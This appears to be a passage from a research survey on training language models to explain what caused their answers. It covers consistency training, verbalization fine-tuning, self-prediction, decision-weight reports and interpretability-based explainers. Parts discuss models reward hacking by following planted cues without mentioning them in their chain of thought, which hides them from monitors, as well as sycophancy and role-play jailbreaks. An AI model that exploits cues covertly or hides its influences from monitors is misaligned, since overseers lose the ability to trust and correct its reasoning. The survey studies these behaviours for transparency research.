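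For this reason, bias-augmented consistency training is not strictly training in causal self-explanation. It makes the statement "the cue did not matter" true more often, but gives the model no practice in telling when it is true and when it is false. An explanation is most useful in the cases where the cue still affects the answer after training.

Training a model to ignore an influence also requires someone to have identified it and judged it illegitimate. A loan applicant's employment history should affect a recommendation, so a lender would want the model to report its effect rather than ignore it. And the method needs a version of the prompt without the influence. Chua and colleagues point out that no such version exists for the order of answer options, since the options must appear in some order.

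Later users of the method have treated it as a way to make models robust. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Google's Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash models. The aim was to stop the models from adopting users' wrong opinions (sycophancy) and complying with harmful requests disguised as role-play or fiction (jailbreaks). In the sycophancy tests, the trained models chose the user's wrong answer less often, and their scores on ordinary exam questions did not fall. Training on responses from the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, which Chua and colleagues had used as targets, generally worked less well than training on fresh responses from the model being trained.

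Irpan and colleagues also tried a variant that trains the model to have the same internal activations on the shared part of the two prompts, whether or not a cue comes before it. This variant reduced sycophancy about as well as training on the text did. Because it uses no response text, it cannot be teaching the model what to write in its reasoning, which makes it especially clear that the aim is to stop the cue from having an effect.

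### Verbalization fine-tuning

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a model to admit when a cue had influenced it. They were concerned with reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a high reward during reinforcement learning. A person or program monitoring the chain of thought will miss the hack if it doesn't appear there. Their method, verbalization fine-tuning, comes before the reinforcement learning and is meant to ensure that, if the model learns to exploit a cue, this will be explicit in its chain of thought.

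As in the earlier method, the training text starts from the reasoning the model gives without a cue. A language model then edits this reasoning as little as possible so that it reaches the cued answer and attributes the change to the cue. The edited text must give a reason for the cue's influence, and a vague remark that the model was "affected" is not allowed. To vary the results, each rewrite follows three guidelines drawn at random from a pool, such as mentioning the cue briefly or avoiding the word "bias". According to Hase and Potts, Turpin and colleagues rewrote the responses in which a monitor had failed to notice the cue's influence.

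One of the resulting examples concerns a state law against buying from companies that trade with Cuba. The reasoning starts with the law's conflict with federal policy, which suggests that the law is unconstitutional. It then states that the model's initial response favoured option B and that this is now drawing the analysis towards B, and it concludes that the law is constitutional. Bias-augmented consistency training would have kept the original reasoning and answer.

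Two kinds of cue appeared in this fine-tuning: the black squares, and a wrong answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply. Turpin and colleagues held out five others:

- a statement that a Stanford professor favours an answer
- a copy of the question with a wrong answer among the worked examples
- metadata with a field that contains an answer
- a short Python function that checks for a particular answer
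- a system message that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer

They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on questions where a held-out cue pointed to a wrong answer and that answer earned the reward. The model therefore did best by following the cue instead of trying to solve the problem. For comparison, they put two other models through the same reinforcement learning, one with no preparation and one that had first received bias-augmented consistency training. Another language model, told which cue to look for, judged whether each response admitted the cue's influence. To count, a response had to use the cue as a significant part of its reasoning, not just mention it in passing.

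When the held-out cues swayed its response, the model admitted their influence 8% of the time before any training and 43% of the time after verbalization fine-tuning. The next table shows the rates after reinforcement learning.

| Preparation | Swayed responses that admit the cue | All responses that follow the cue without admitting it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 88% |
| Bias-augmented consistency training | 1% | 99% |
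| Verbalization fine-tuning | 94% | 6% |

By this stage the models followed the cue almost every time, so the two columns measure nearly the same thing. If every response follows the cue and 94% admit it, the other 6% follow it without admitting it. Verbalization fine-tuning did nothing to stop the model from exploiting the cues, but someone reading the reasoning text would find out.

The consistency-trained model did slightly worse than the one with no preparation. The reinforcement learning rewarded the model for undoing the consistency training, so this result isn't a fair test of that method as a defence against cues in ordinary use. It does show a weakness of removing an influence without teaching the model to report it. When a new incentive restores the influence, the reasoning text is no more likely to mention it than before.

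### How new the test was

The rise from 8% to 43% is the clearer evidence of transfer. It shows that a model trained to admit two kinds of cue will also admit five others some of the time. This transfer is limited to the hint setting. Turpin and colleagues describe the held-out cues as fairly similar to the training cues, and all seven point to one answer option in a multiple-choice question.

The 94% comes from five cues that were new to verbalization fine-tuning but that the model had met throughout its reinforcement learning before the final measurement. Turpin and colleagues therefore also tested cues left out of the reinforcement learning. The habit of following cues spread to these, which swayed 68% to 72% of responses depending on the model. The model given verbalization fine-tuning admitted the influence in 74% of its swayed responses. It followed a cue without saying so in 15% of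 all responses, compared with 63% for the model without preparation and 66% for the consistency-trained one. This advantage is smaller than in the main experiment but still large, and it is better evidence of what the model would do with a cue that its reward had not specifically favoured.

### Whether the model learnt to mention every suggestion

Neither figure in the table shows whether a model claims that every suggestion it sees determined its answer. To check for this, Turpin and colleagues averaged recall with specificity, which falls when a model claims an influence that was absent. This average, called balanced accuracy, is 50% for any model that always claims influence or never does.

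Directly after verbalization fine-tuning, specificity was 96% on the trained cues and 97% on the held-out ones, so the model rarely claimed an influence that was absent. Its main error was failing to admit real influences. Balanced accuracy was 78% on the trained cues and 68% on the held-out ones, which implies that the model admitted about 60% and 40% of real influences, respectively.

During reinforcement learning, balanced accuracy on the held-out cues rose from 68% to a peak of 77%, then fell to 57% as the model came to mention the cue almost every time. If it was by then admitting 94% of real influences, it was also claiming influence in about 80% of the responses where there was none. At the end of training, every response followed the cue, which left no unswayed responses from which to calculate specificity. The headline figure of 94% therefore comes from a point in training at which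 a model that always blamed the cue would have scored higher.

Turpin and colleagues reply that always admitting influence is the best policy when the cue always decides the answer, and they expect a more realistic mixture of tasks would prevent the problem. They may be right, but they did not test this. It is also unclear why admissions rose so steeply, since the reward depended on the answer and not on the admission. A likely reason is that responses that mention the cue are more likely to end with the cued answer, so reinforcement learning strengthened both.

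The wording of the admissions fits that explanation. After fine-tuning, most of them gave both the cued answer and the answer that the model's own analysis supported, so a reader could see what the model would answer without the cue. After reinforcement learning, they more often resembled "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C." A reader learns about the cue from this, but not whether the model would have answered differently without it, or what that answer would have been. The judge counted such ambiguous cases as admissions.

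The model also used some of this language on questions with no cue in them. In one response it wrote that its "data" indicated the correct answer, and in another that it was biased towards one of the first options it had considered. The second remark could be false, a habit left over from fine-tuning the model to blame its earlier replies, or it could correctly report an effect of option order. Turpin and colleagues could not tell which, and nobody had tested this by changing the order of the options.

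Even the high specificity before reinforcement learning could come from a simpler rule, which is to credit the cue only when the model's own answer matches it. The cues pointed at wrong answers, so a model that had resisted one would usually have chosen a different option, and the rule would avoid most false claims. It works badly in ordinary use, where people often suggest an answer that the model would have given anyway. Karvonen and colleagues later built a test that rules out this shortcut, because the model's answer agrees with the cue on every item. Hase and Potts also counted false claims against a model when they compared verbalization fine-tuning with their own method. Verbalization fine-tuning raised G-mean by 5 points, and their method raised it by 27.

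## Training models to predict their answers and report their decision weights

When a model's free-text explanation mentions that a cue influenced it, someone has to judge whether the mention counts as an admission. Two groups of researchers avoided this problem by asking models for simpler facts about themselves, such as the second letter of an answer or a number on a scale, which a program can check against what the model does.

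*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict their own answers. These predictions give a model's output without identifying what in the input produced it, so they are not causal self-explanations. But self-prediction could be a step towards them, because a model that could predict its answer to any prompt could predict its answers to a prompt with and without an edit, and the difference would show whether the edit mattered.

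### Self-prediction training

The researchers first asked a model an ordinary question, such as which country comes next after Laos, Peru and Fiji. In a separate conversation, they asked what the second character of its response would be if it were asked that question. If the model had answered "Togo" the first time, the correct reply was "o".

They asked for a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and just answer the question. The model also had to reply without a chain of thought, because finding the second letter would be trivial if it could write "Togo" first.

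Other properties included the first or third word of the response, whether a number was even or odd, whether the chosen option was one of two named options, and whether the model had made the more wealth-seeking choice. Binder and colleagues finetuned each model on about 30,000 such examples from six datasets and tested it on six others. The test datasets were often similar to the training datasets. For example, training used sequences of countries and colours where the test used sequences of animals, and moral choices about wealth and power where the test used choices about short-term gain and survival.

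Average accuracy on the new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 16.3% to 37.3% for GPT-3.5. Part of this gain came from the models refusing less often, which has nothing to do with self-knowledge. They refused about half of the hypothetical questions before training but rarely refused afterward, and the researchers counted each refusal as a wrong prediction.

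The averages also combine easy and hard properties. After training, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting whether its answer would be one of two named options rose from 77.5% to 92.3%. Its accuracy rose from 19.0% to 49.8% for the answer's second character, but only from 7.4% to 8.8% for the third word. Binder and colleagues therefore compared each result with a baseline that always guesses the model's most common answer to that type of question. The untrained models did about as well as this baseline overall. After training, GPT-4o beat it on some properties but not on others, such as the third word.

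### The privileged access test

A model that predicts its own behaviour well may have learnt only what another model could learn from the same 30,000 examples of that behaviour. The privileged access test checks for this by training two models, A and B, on the same examples of A's behaviour, then asking both to predict what A will do on new questions. If A does better, it may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that B lacks despite the same training. Binder and colleagues call this "introspection".

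A could also win because B is a weaker model, so the researchers ran the test in both directions where they could. They also gave B a slight advantage. Training A to predict itself changes A's answers a little, and B learnt from the answers A gave after that change. The table shows accuracy on the new datasets for three of the four models.

| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of another model's predictions |
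|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| GPT-4 | 48.6% | 34.9% (GPT-4o) |

Llama and GPT-4o each predicted their own answers better than the other model predicted them. Llama had this advantage even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points, and it had none on the datasets used in training.

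Training GPT-4o on more data narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a separate run, its accuracy at predicting Llama rose from 30.8% after 1,000 examples to about 35% after 5,000, then stayed there up to 30,000. Compared with 35%, Llama's advantage is about 13 points instead of 17. Telling GPT-4o that it was predicting another model made almost no difference.

The self-trained models were also better at predicting how likely their different answers were. If a model names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, an ideal prediction of the second letter gives "a" a probability of 70%. On animal sequences, self-prediction training reduced the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7, even though the training examples recorded only the most likely answer to each question. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, had a gap of 21.3. The advantage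 did not hold for every property. For moral choices, Llama's gap was 25.3 points and GPT-4o's was 19.5.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. For example, a model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might first compute "Fuji" internally and then extract the "u". GPT-4o correctly predicted the first word of its response 61.6% of the time, the second 15.1% and the third 8.6%. This decline fits their account, because to predict the third word by simulation, the model would have to work out the first two without writing them down.

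If this is the mechanism, A predicts itself well because the same network produces both the answer and the prediction. A's advantage over B is then real but less impressive than the word "introspection" suggests. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a related objection, that one model may predict itself better than it predicts another because the two differ in training data or learning tendencies. Running the test in both directions rules out the possibility that B is just less capable, but not that each model's habits are hard for the other to imitate.

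Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add that privileged access is necessary for introspection in a strong sense but does not establish it. They would also want evidence of a separate process that monitors the model's other computations, which behaviour alone cannot provide. They also worry that finetuning may install a mechanism for one task without developing a general capacity for self-report. This second concern matters more here, because a causal self-explanation need not come from introspection, and success on one task would give little reason to expect transfer if the concern is right. Later researchers have applied the privileged access test to other kinds of explanation, with conflicting results.

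### Changing the behaviour afterwards

If the trained models had memorised facts about how they answer, their predictions should become outdated when their answers change. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that had learnt to predict its own answers and finetuned it on 1,000 questions with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples required the model to predict its answers. The finetuning also changed GPT-4o's answers to many other questions, and the researchers asked it to predict its answers to those.

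GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour on 35.4% of the questions where its behaviour had changed, and its old behaviour on 21.7%. The difference was clearest for moral choices with two options, where the predictions matched the new choice in 76% of cases and the old one in 24%. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern, with averages of 33.6% for new behaviour and 12.2% for old.

The predictions had therefore mostly moved with the behaviour, even though nobody had trained the models to predict their new answers. This is useful for self-explanation because developers finetune models repeatedly and would like to avoid relabelling the training data each time. The evidence is indirect, because Binder and colleagues did not test whether a second model trained on the same data could also predict the changes, though they think such a model would be unlikely to shift in the same way. The results were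 weaker for GPT-3.5 and Llama. When Llama predicted whether its answer would be one of two named options, its predictions matched its old behaviour about 70% of the time.

The models also lost the ability to predict their own behaviour when the researchers used more than 1,000 examples to change it. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would reduce this loss, but the main experiment did not include them.

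### Where self-prediction failed

In earlier experiments, Binder and colleagues had asked models to predict properties that depend on more of the response, such as the main character's name in a story the model would write, the length of an explanation, and whether a film review would be positive. Most models did no better than guessing the most common answer. The researchers think this is because the models would have to simulate too much text at once.

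They then tested whether self-prediction training had improved other kinds of self-knowledge. As a control, they finetuned another copy of GPT-4o on similar tasks with worked examples in the prompt, so that it could learn the tasks without predicting itself. On a broad test of situational awareness, which covers a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, the original model scored 0.47, the control 0.49 and the self-prediction model 0.48. Scores rose from 0.26 to 0.41 on one part of the test, but that part involves predicting the model's own output tokens, which is very close to the training task. A test of whether copies of the model could coordinate without communicating showed no meaningful benefit.

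In one of these tests, from the hint setting, the user mentioned that a Stanford professor favoured option B, and the researchers asked the model afterwards whether it would have changed its answer if the user had not mentioned B. In another, they asked the model whether it would change an answer if the user followed up with "Are you sure?" In a third, the model had to predict whether its answer to a question would be correct. The original, control and self-prediction models all scored between about 47% and 55% on these tests, roughly what guessing would achieve on a balanced set of yes/no questions.

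The experiment with the professor's remark directly tests the idea that self-prediction could lead to causal self-explanation. A model could answer correctly by predicting its response to the question without the remark and comparing that with the response it had given. Its training had covered multiple-choice questions and predictions about which option it would choose, but there the prompt quoted the exact question whose answer the model had to predict. Here the model had to construct that question itself by leaving out part of the conversation, while the remark and its own answer were still in the context. It also had to compare two answers. The trained skill did not transfer to the hint setting by itself, though the test does not show which of these steps caused the failure.

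Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the specific ability they trained has no practical use, because anyone who wants to know the second character of a model's response can run the model and look. They present it as a simple case for studying self-knowledge, and say that they did not succeed on more complex tasks or on tasks that required generalisation beyond the training distribution.

### Instilling decision weights

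Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, started from a different limitation of self-prediction. A model could predict the second letter of its answer by simulating the answer, without being able to report why it gave that answer. They wanted models to report the factors behind a decision, and they made those factors measurable by training them into the models.

They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Every option has five numerical attributes, and each character has a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. A positive weight means that the character prefers more of the attribute, and a negative weight means less. The character chooses the option with the higher score:

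score(o) = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

Here ωᵢ is the weight on attribute i, and oᵢ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that attributes measured in different units are comparable. The table shows the calculation for one choice with invented numbers, using values between 0 and 1.

| Attribute | Weight | Condo A | Condo B | Contribution to A | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
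| Floor area | 60 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 54 | 24 |
| Ceiling height | −40 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −32 | −12 |
| Natural light | 20 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 | 18 |
| Quiet surroundings | 70 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 14 | 42 |
| Walkability | −10 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −4 | −7 |
| Score | | | | 42 | 65 |

Macbeth chooses condo B. The weights also determine which changes would alter the choice. If condo A were as quiet as condo B, its score would rise by 28 points to 70, and Macbeth would choose it instead. Doubling condo A's walkability from 0.4 to 0.8 would lower its score by 4 points and leave the choice unchanged. An accurate report of the weights therefore lets a reader predict what Macbeth would choose if the condos were different, although it describes a standing preference and not the cause of one particular answer.

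Plunkett and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, or 5,000 in total. The training data contained the options and the character's choice but never the weights. The weights were random, so the models could not guess them from common sense. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer small condos with low ceilings as large ones with high ceilings.

### Scoring the reports

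The models might not have learnt the weights exactly, so the researchers estimated the ones they used. They had each model make 50 new choices for each character and fitted a logistic regression to those choices. The regression estimates how strongly the rescaled difference between the two options on each attribute shifts the odds towards one of them. These learned weights correlated closely with the ones the researchers had tried to instil (r = 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none).

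To collect the reports, they showed the model two options and told it to decide between them but output only how heavily it had weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100. They did this ten times for each character and averaged the replies. Every choice and every report came from a separate conversation, so the model could not infer the weights from its earlier choices.

Before any training on reports, the weights the models reported correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the original models, which had not been finetuned on the characters' choices, correlated with the same learned weights at 0.10 and −0.01. Finetuning on choices alone had therefore given the models some ability to state the preferences behind those choices.

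The researchers then finetuned the models on only 50 correct reports, one for each of 50 characters, and tested the models on the other 50 characters. They repeated the process with the two groups swapped. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For GPT-4o, the share of variation that the two sets of numbers have in common, which is the square of the correlation, rose from about 29% to 55%. The highest correlation researchers have found when people report their own decision weights is about 0.80.

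The labels in this training were the target weights that the researchers had tried to instil in the model, not the weights it had learned. Strictly, an accurate self-report should describe the learned weights. Plunkett and colleagues used the target weights because the model's deviations from them probably reflect common sense, such as the assumption that most people want a larger condo, and they did not want the model to improve merely by reporting these biases. The two sets of weights were close enough that most of the labels would have been roughly right.

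A report can also contain errors and still correlate highly with the true weights. A model that reported every weight at half its true size would score as well as one that reported them exactly. This error wouldn't affect predictions of the model's choices, because halving every weight doesn't change which option scores higher. But a report can also correlate well overall and still have two close weights in the wrong order, which would mislead a reader about a choice that depends on those two attributes.

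### Transfer to preferences nobody had instilled

Plunkett and colleagues next tested the models on 100 new characters making new kinds of decision, such as Jean Valjean choosing between breakfast cereals. The models had not been trained to have preferences for these characters, so their choices reflected what they already assumed about each one. The researchers estimated the weights behind these native preferences from 100 choices per character, and compared them with the weights the models reported before and after being trained to report their weights.

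| Preferences | Model | Correlation before report training | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instilled, other characters | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Instilled, other characters | GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Native, new characters | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Native, new characters | GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The gains on native preferences were at least as large as those on instilled ones, so the training did more than make the models better at retrieving weights that finetuning had put there. Transfer to native preferences is also more useful, because users mostly want explanations of behaviour that nobody deliberately instilled.

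Much of the test was the same as in training, however. The models received the same instructions, still chose between two options described by five numbers, and replied in the same format, with five attribute names and a number from −100 to 100 for each. The prompt named every candidate cause, so the models only had to assign each one a number. The test therefore measured transfer to new decisions and to preferences with a new origin, but not to a new explanation format or type of behaviour.

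The researchers also kept the linear model when they measured native preferences. A weighted sum had determined the choices in the training data for the instilled preferences, but the models' native choices could follow other rules. For example, a model might reject any cereal above a certain sugar content and ignore the other attributes. The regression would still summarise this rule as five weights, and the model's report has no way to express it. The experiment therefore tests whether the report agrees with the best linear summary of the choices, not whether the model could describe a threshold or an interaction between attributes.

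Common sense is also harder to rule out in this test. The original models could not guess random weights, but many outsiders could guess that Jean Valjean, a poor man for much of *Les Misérables*, would prefer a cheap cereal. A comparison with a second model trained on the same choices would show whether the reports contain anything beyond such guesses, but Plunkett and colleagues did not make one. For instilled preferences, the comparison would probably show little privileged access, because both of their models had learnt nearly the same weights from the same 5,000 choices and either could presumably report the other's.

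Part of the gain may come from learning how to use the scale. When asked how "heavily" it weighted the noise of a vacuum cleaner, a model might answer 80 to mean that noise was important, although on this scale it should answer −80 because less noise is better. About half of the weights in the training examples were negative, so 50 examples might be enough to correct this misunderstanding. The correlation would then rise for both native and instilled preferences, even if the model knew no more about its choices than before. The reported correlations do not distinguish this effect from better self-knowledge.

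The researchers think the training probably does not generalise very far yet. They tested it only on choices between options with several attributes, and they propose training on a more varied set of self-reports.

### Where the reports come from

Plunkett and colleagues describe the weights as features of "internal processes", but measured them only from the models' choices. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) therefore groups their experiments with those of Binder and colleagues, as work on whether models can describe features of their own output distributions.

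It is also unclear whether the model's decision process produces its reports. The model might detect the weights as it compares two condos and then report them. But Plunkett and colleagues raise the possibility that finetuning on Macbeth's choices separately taught the model to choose as Macbeth would and to repeat a description of his preferences. The description would be accurate even if the model never drew on its decision process, because the model would have learned both from the same training data.

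Both mechanisms would give the same reports for the preferences in these experiments. Their reports would differ if something other than the stored preferences affected a choice. Suppose a user mentions that a friend loves condo A, and the model chooses A although its usual weights favour B. A model that reads the weights from the decision as it happens might detect the shift, whereas one that repeats a stored description would report Macbeth's usual preferences and miss the reason for this choice. Plunkett and colleagues did not run such a test.

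## Training on labels made by interpretability methods

Plunkett and colleagues knew roughly what the right answer was when they scored a model's report of Macbeth's preferences, because they had chosen the preferences themselves. For behaviour that nobody built in, researchers need another source of correct explanations, such as an interpretability method. This is a procedure for analysing a model from outside, for example by deleting a word from the input and recording how the output changes. The researchers run the method on many inputs, turn each result into a short text, and finetune a model to produce that text when asked the matching question. The trained model can then answer new questions of the same kind without anyone running the method again.

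Li, Guo and colleagues tried this with three methods in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (November 2025, revised February 2026). They used each method to answer a different question about a target model, then trained an explainer model to predict the answers. The explainer was either a copy of the target or a different model, so every experiment also tested for privileged access.

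The target model stayed frozen, so even a copy of it learnt to explain the model it had been before training. Li and colleagues accept that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense, but argue that explaining existing models is more useful than requiring self-explanation in the strict sense. Guo and an overlapping group at MIT later studied what happens when the explained model changes during training.

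### Describing an internal feature

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features, each of which tends to respond to a narrow range of text, such as city names. Li and colleagues used descriptions of such features from Neuronpedia, a public database, as their labels. A language model had written each description after seeing examples of text that activated the feature.

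The explainer was given a feature in its input where a word would normally go and was asked what the feature meant. The features came from the target model, Llama 3.1 8B, which had about 130,000 in each layer. Another language model compared the explainer's descriptions of 1,550 held-out features with the published descriptions and scored the match from 0 to 100. A trained copy of the target averaged 76. Reusing the description of the most similar training feature scored 59, and prompting an untrained copy scored 40.

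Among the other explainers, Qwen3-8B scored 70. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64, or 74 when the researchers first trained a component to translate the target's activations into its own. But Llama 3 8B, the target's immediate predecessor, scored 77, matching the target's own score. The explainer receives the feature in the form the target represents it internally, and a close relative with nearly the same representations can evidently explain it equally well. Li and colleagues also found that explainers generally did better the more their activations resembled the target's. The target's advantage in explaining its own features therefore seems to come from representations that its close relatives share.

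The explainer had trained only on single features, but the training transferred to two somewhat different kinds of input, whole activations and differences between two activations. Li and colleagues measured how well a simulator could use each description to predict where in a text the activation would be strong. For whole activations, the correlation was 0.50 for the trained explainer, 0.43 for an untrained copy and 0.21 for a trained Qwen3-8B. For differences, the correlations were 0.32, 0.21 and 0.12, in the same order.

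The copy of the target also needed much less training data than Qwen3-8B. With 1,024 features per layer, 0.8% of the full set, the copy reached 71% of its final score on held-out features, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its own. This is useful in practice because feature descriptions are expensive to produce. These descriptions are not causal self-explanations, however, because describing what activates a feature doesn't identify what caused any particular output.

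### Predicting the effect of replacing an activation

Activation patching tests whether a particular activation affects an output. Suppose a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researcher runs it on "Rome is the capital of", copies an activation from that run, and puts it in the corresponding place while the model processes the sentence about Paris. If the answer becomes "Italy", the activation at that place carried information that determined the answer.

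Li and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-8B, replacing activations across a quarter of the layers at a time. They asked the explainer how the output would change if a given vector were added at a given token and set of layers. To be fully correct, a reply had to state whether the answer would change and what it would be afterwards. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B was fully correct 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same labels and 5% for Qwen3-8B without this training.

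Predicting whether the answer changes may be easier than it looks. The paper's appendix breaks down the data for a parallel experiment with Llama 3.1 8B as the target and about 13,500 training examples. Li and colleagues had balanced this data to prevent the explainer from relying on position, but position was still a strong predictor of whether the answer changed. For example, replacing the last token of the subject (such as "Paris") in the earliest layers changed the answer in 1,101 of 1,203 training examples. By these counts, a rule based only on the kind of token and the set of layers would correctly predict whether the answer changed on 82% of the test items. However, the rule could not supply the new answer, and it does not explain the 10-point gap between the two explainers.

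### Predicting the effect of removing a hint

In the remaining experiment, Li and colleagues trained models to explain how hints affected their own answers. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and added a line such as "Hint: The answer is B", with a randomly chosen letter. They recorded Qwen3-8B's most likely answer letter with and without the hint, using no chain of thought. They then asked the explainer, "If the hint were removed how would the assistant answer change?" As with activation patching, a fully correct reply had to say whether the answer would change and name the resulting answer.

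The training set had 12,642 examples and the test set had 1,395. Removing the hint changed the answer in about 67% of each set. The table shows results on the test set. The middle column averages the F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) for changed and unchanged answers, so an explainer that always predicted a change would score about 40.

| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Fully correct reply | Whether the answer changes (F1) | Correct letter without the hint |
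|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 87.0 | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 70.5 | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 44.4 | 35.3% |

The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, so it rarely acknowledged that the hint might have made a difference. It named the right letter for 96.4% of the answers that stayed the same but only 10.3% of those that changed. After training, its replies were fully correct on five out of six questions.

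An explainer can do well on this test simply by answering the question without the hint and comparing its answer with the hinted one. If they differ, it predicts that removing the hint would change the target's answer to the explainer's. This works because the target, Qwen3-8B, nearly always followed the hint. A random hint should disagree with Qwen3-8B's own answer about 75% of the time, and removing the hint changed the answer 67% of the time, so the model must have followed roughly nine in ten of the hints it disagreed with. An explainer that could reliably predict Qwen3-8B's answer without the hint would therefore be right about whether the answer changed on more than 90% of items, even if it could not tell which hints the model had resisted.

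This is still a legitimate way to reach a correct causal self-explanation, because the user wants to know what would happen without the hint. It would also explain why Qwen3-8B outperformed Llama 3.1 8B by 25 points on fully correct replies, the widest gap in the three experiments. Qwen3-8B can answer the question without the hint, whereas Llama 3.1 8B has to learn which questions Qwen3-8B gets wrong and which wrong option it chooses. Binder and colleagues suggested that their models use the same kind of self-simulation. But the strategy would fail with a cue that the model follows only half the time, because the explainer would have to judge whether this particular cue had worked. The explainer also has to know which part of the input to ignore, which it can tell here from the question about the hint.

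Only the multiple-choice questions were new in the test, so it shows only transfer to new questions. Li and colleagues conclude that privileged access "holds across tasks", meaning that the same comparison gave the same result in separate experiments. They trained a separate explainer for each kind of label and did not test whether learning to describe features or predict patching results helps a model explain the effect of a hint.

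The evidence for privileged access also changed between versions of the paper. The November 2025 version claimed that models explained themselves best on two of the three kinds of label, and the February 2026 version claims this for all three. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, treats trained explainers as less direct evidence for privileged access. It also cites an experiment on sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, in which models predicted their own temperature no better than that of other models.

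### One-word explanations from feature attribution

In the hint experiment, the researchers chose which piece of text to ask about. Feature attribution methods find the piece that influenced the model's answer. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (December 2025), Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka used these methods to train models to pick out an influential word themselves. They worked with the 7B and 13B versions of Tulu 2, an instruction-tuned descendant of Llama 2, on three tasks: judging whether a tweet is positive or negative, deciding whether one sentence implies another, and assigning a news headline to one of four topics.

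To find the influential word in an input x, they replaced each word w in turn with "[REDACTED]" and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer ŷ fell:

I(w | x) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

The researchers turned the word with the largest fall into a label. In "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, that word might be "hate". Each label was an explanation in one of three styles: naming the word, rewriting the sentence with the word redacted, or replacing the word with one that would lead to a different answer, such as "love". The researchers trained a separate model for each style and task on about 50,000 of these explanations, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples to stop the model from losing its other abilities.

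Each model was tested on about 5,000 new inputs from the same task. An explanation passed if editing the input in line with the explanation changed the model's answer in a separate conversation. The table shows the share of explanations that passed before and after training.

| Model and style | Tweets | Sentence pairs | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, name the word | 12.0% → 30.0% | 19.9% → 45.7% | 24.8% → 19.9% |
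| 7B, redact the word | 10.2% → 27.1% | 24.4% → 35.5% | 23.7% → 32.3% |
| 7B, replace the word | 17.3% → 24.1% | 7.6% → 17.0% | 8.7% → 24.9% |
| 13B, name the word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| 13B, redact the word | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| 13B, replace the word | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

The rate rose in 15 of the 18 cases. Finetuning on the correct classifications instead of explanations mostly left the rate unchanged or lowered it, so practising the task did not cause the gains.

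For tweets, pass rates around 30% are close to the maximum possible for the first two styles. The labels, which identify the most influential word, passed only 34% of the time for the 7B model and 30% for the 13B model. With just two possible answers, if redacting one word flips the answer, redacting the most influential word will too, because that lowers the probability of the original answer the most. So on about two thirds of the tweets, no single redaction would have changed the answer, and no one-word explanation in these styles could have passed. When naming words, the 7B model rose from 12% to 30%, most of the way to its maximum of 34%.

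The comparison is less reliable for the other two styles because the researchers excluded explanations that broke the instructions, for instance by changing more than one word. Across 5,000 tweets, the 7B model produced 529 valid replacements before training and 4,215 afterwards. The two pass rates therefore come from very different sets of tweets, and a large part of what the model learnt was how to follow the format. When naming words, it followed the format on 4,600 tweets before training, so those results are the most reliable.

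### Transfer across tasks, lengths and styles

Doi and colleagues tested the 13B model on tasks it had not trained on. In the naming style, training on tweets raised the pass rate by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on headlines. Training directly on those tasks had raised it by 12.2 and 9.6 points, so around half of the benefit carried over. In the other two styles, models did poorly at producing faithful explanations on unfamiliar tasks.

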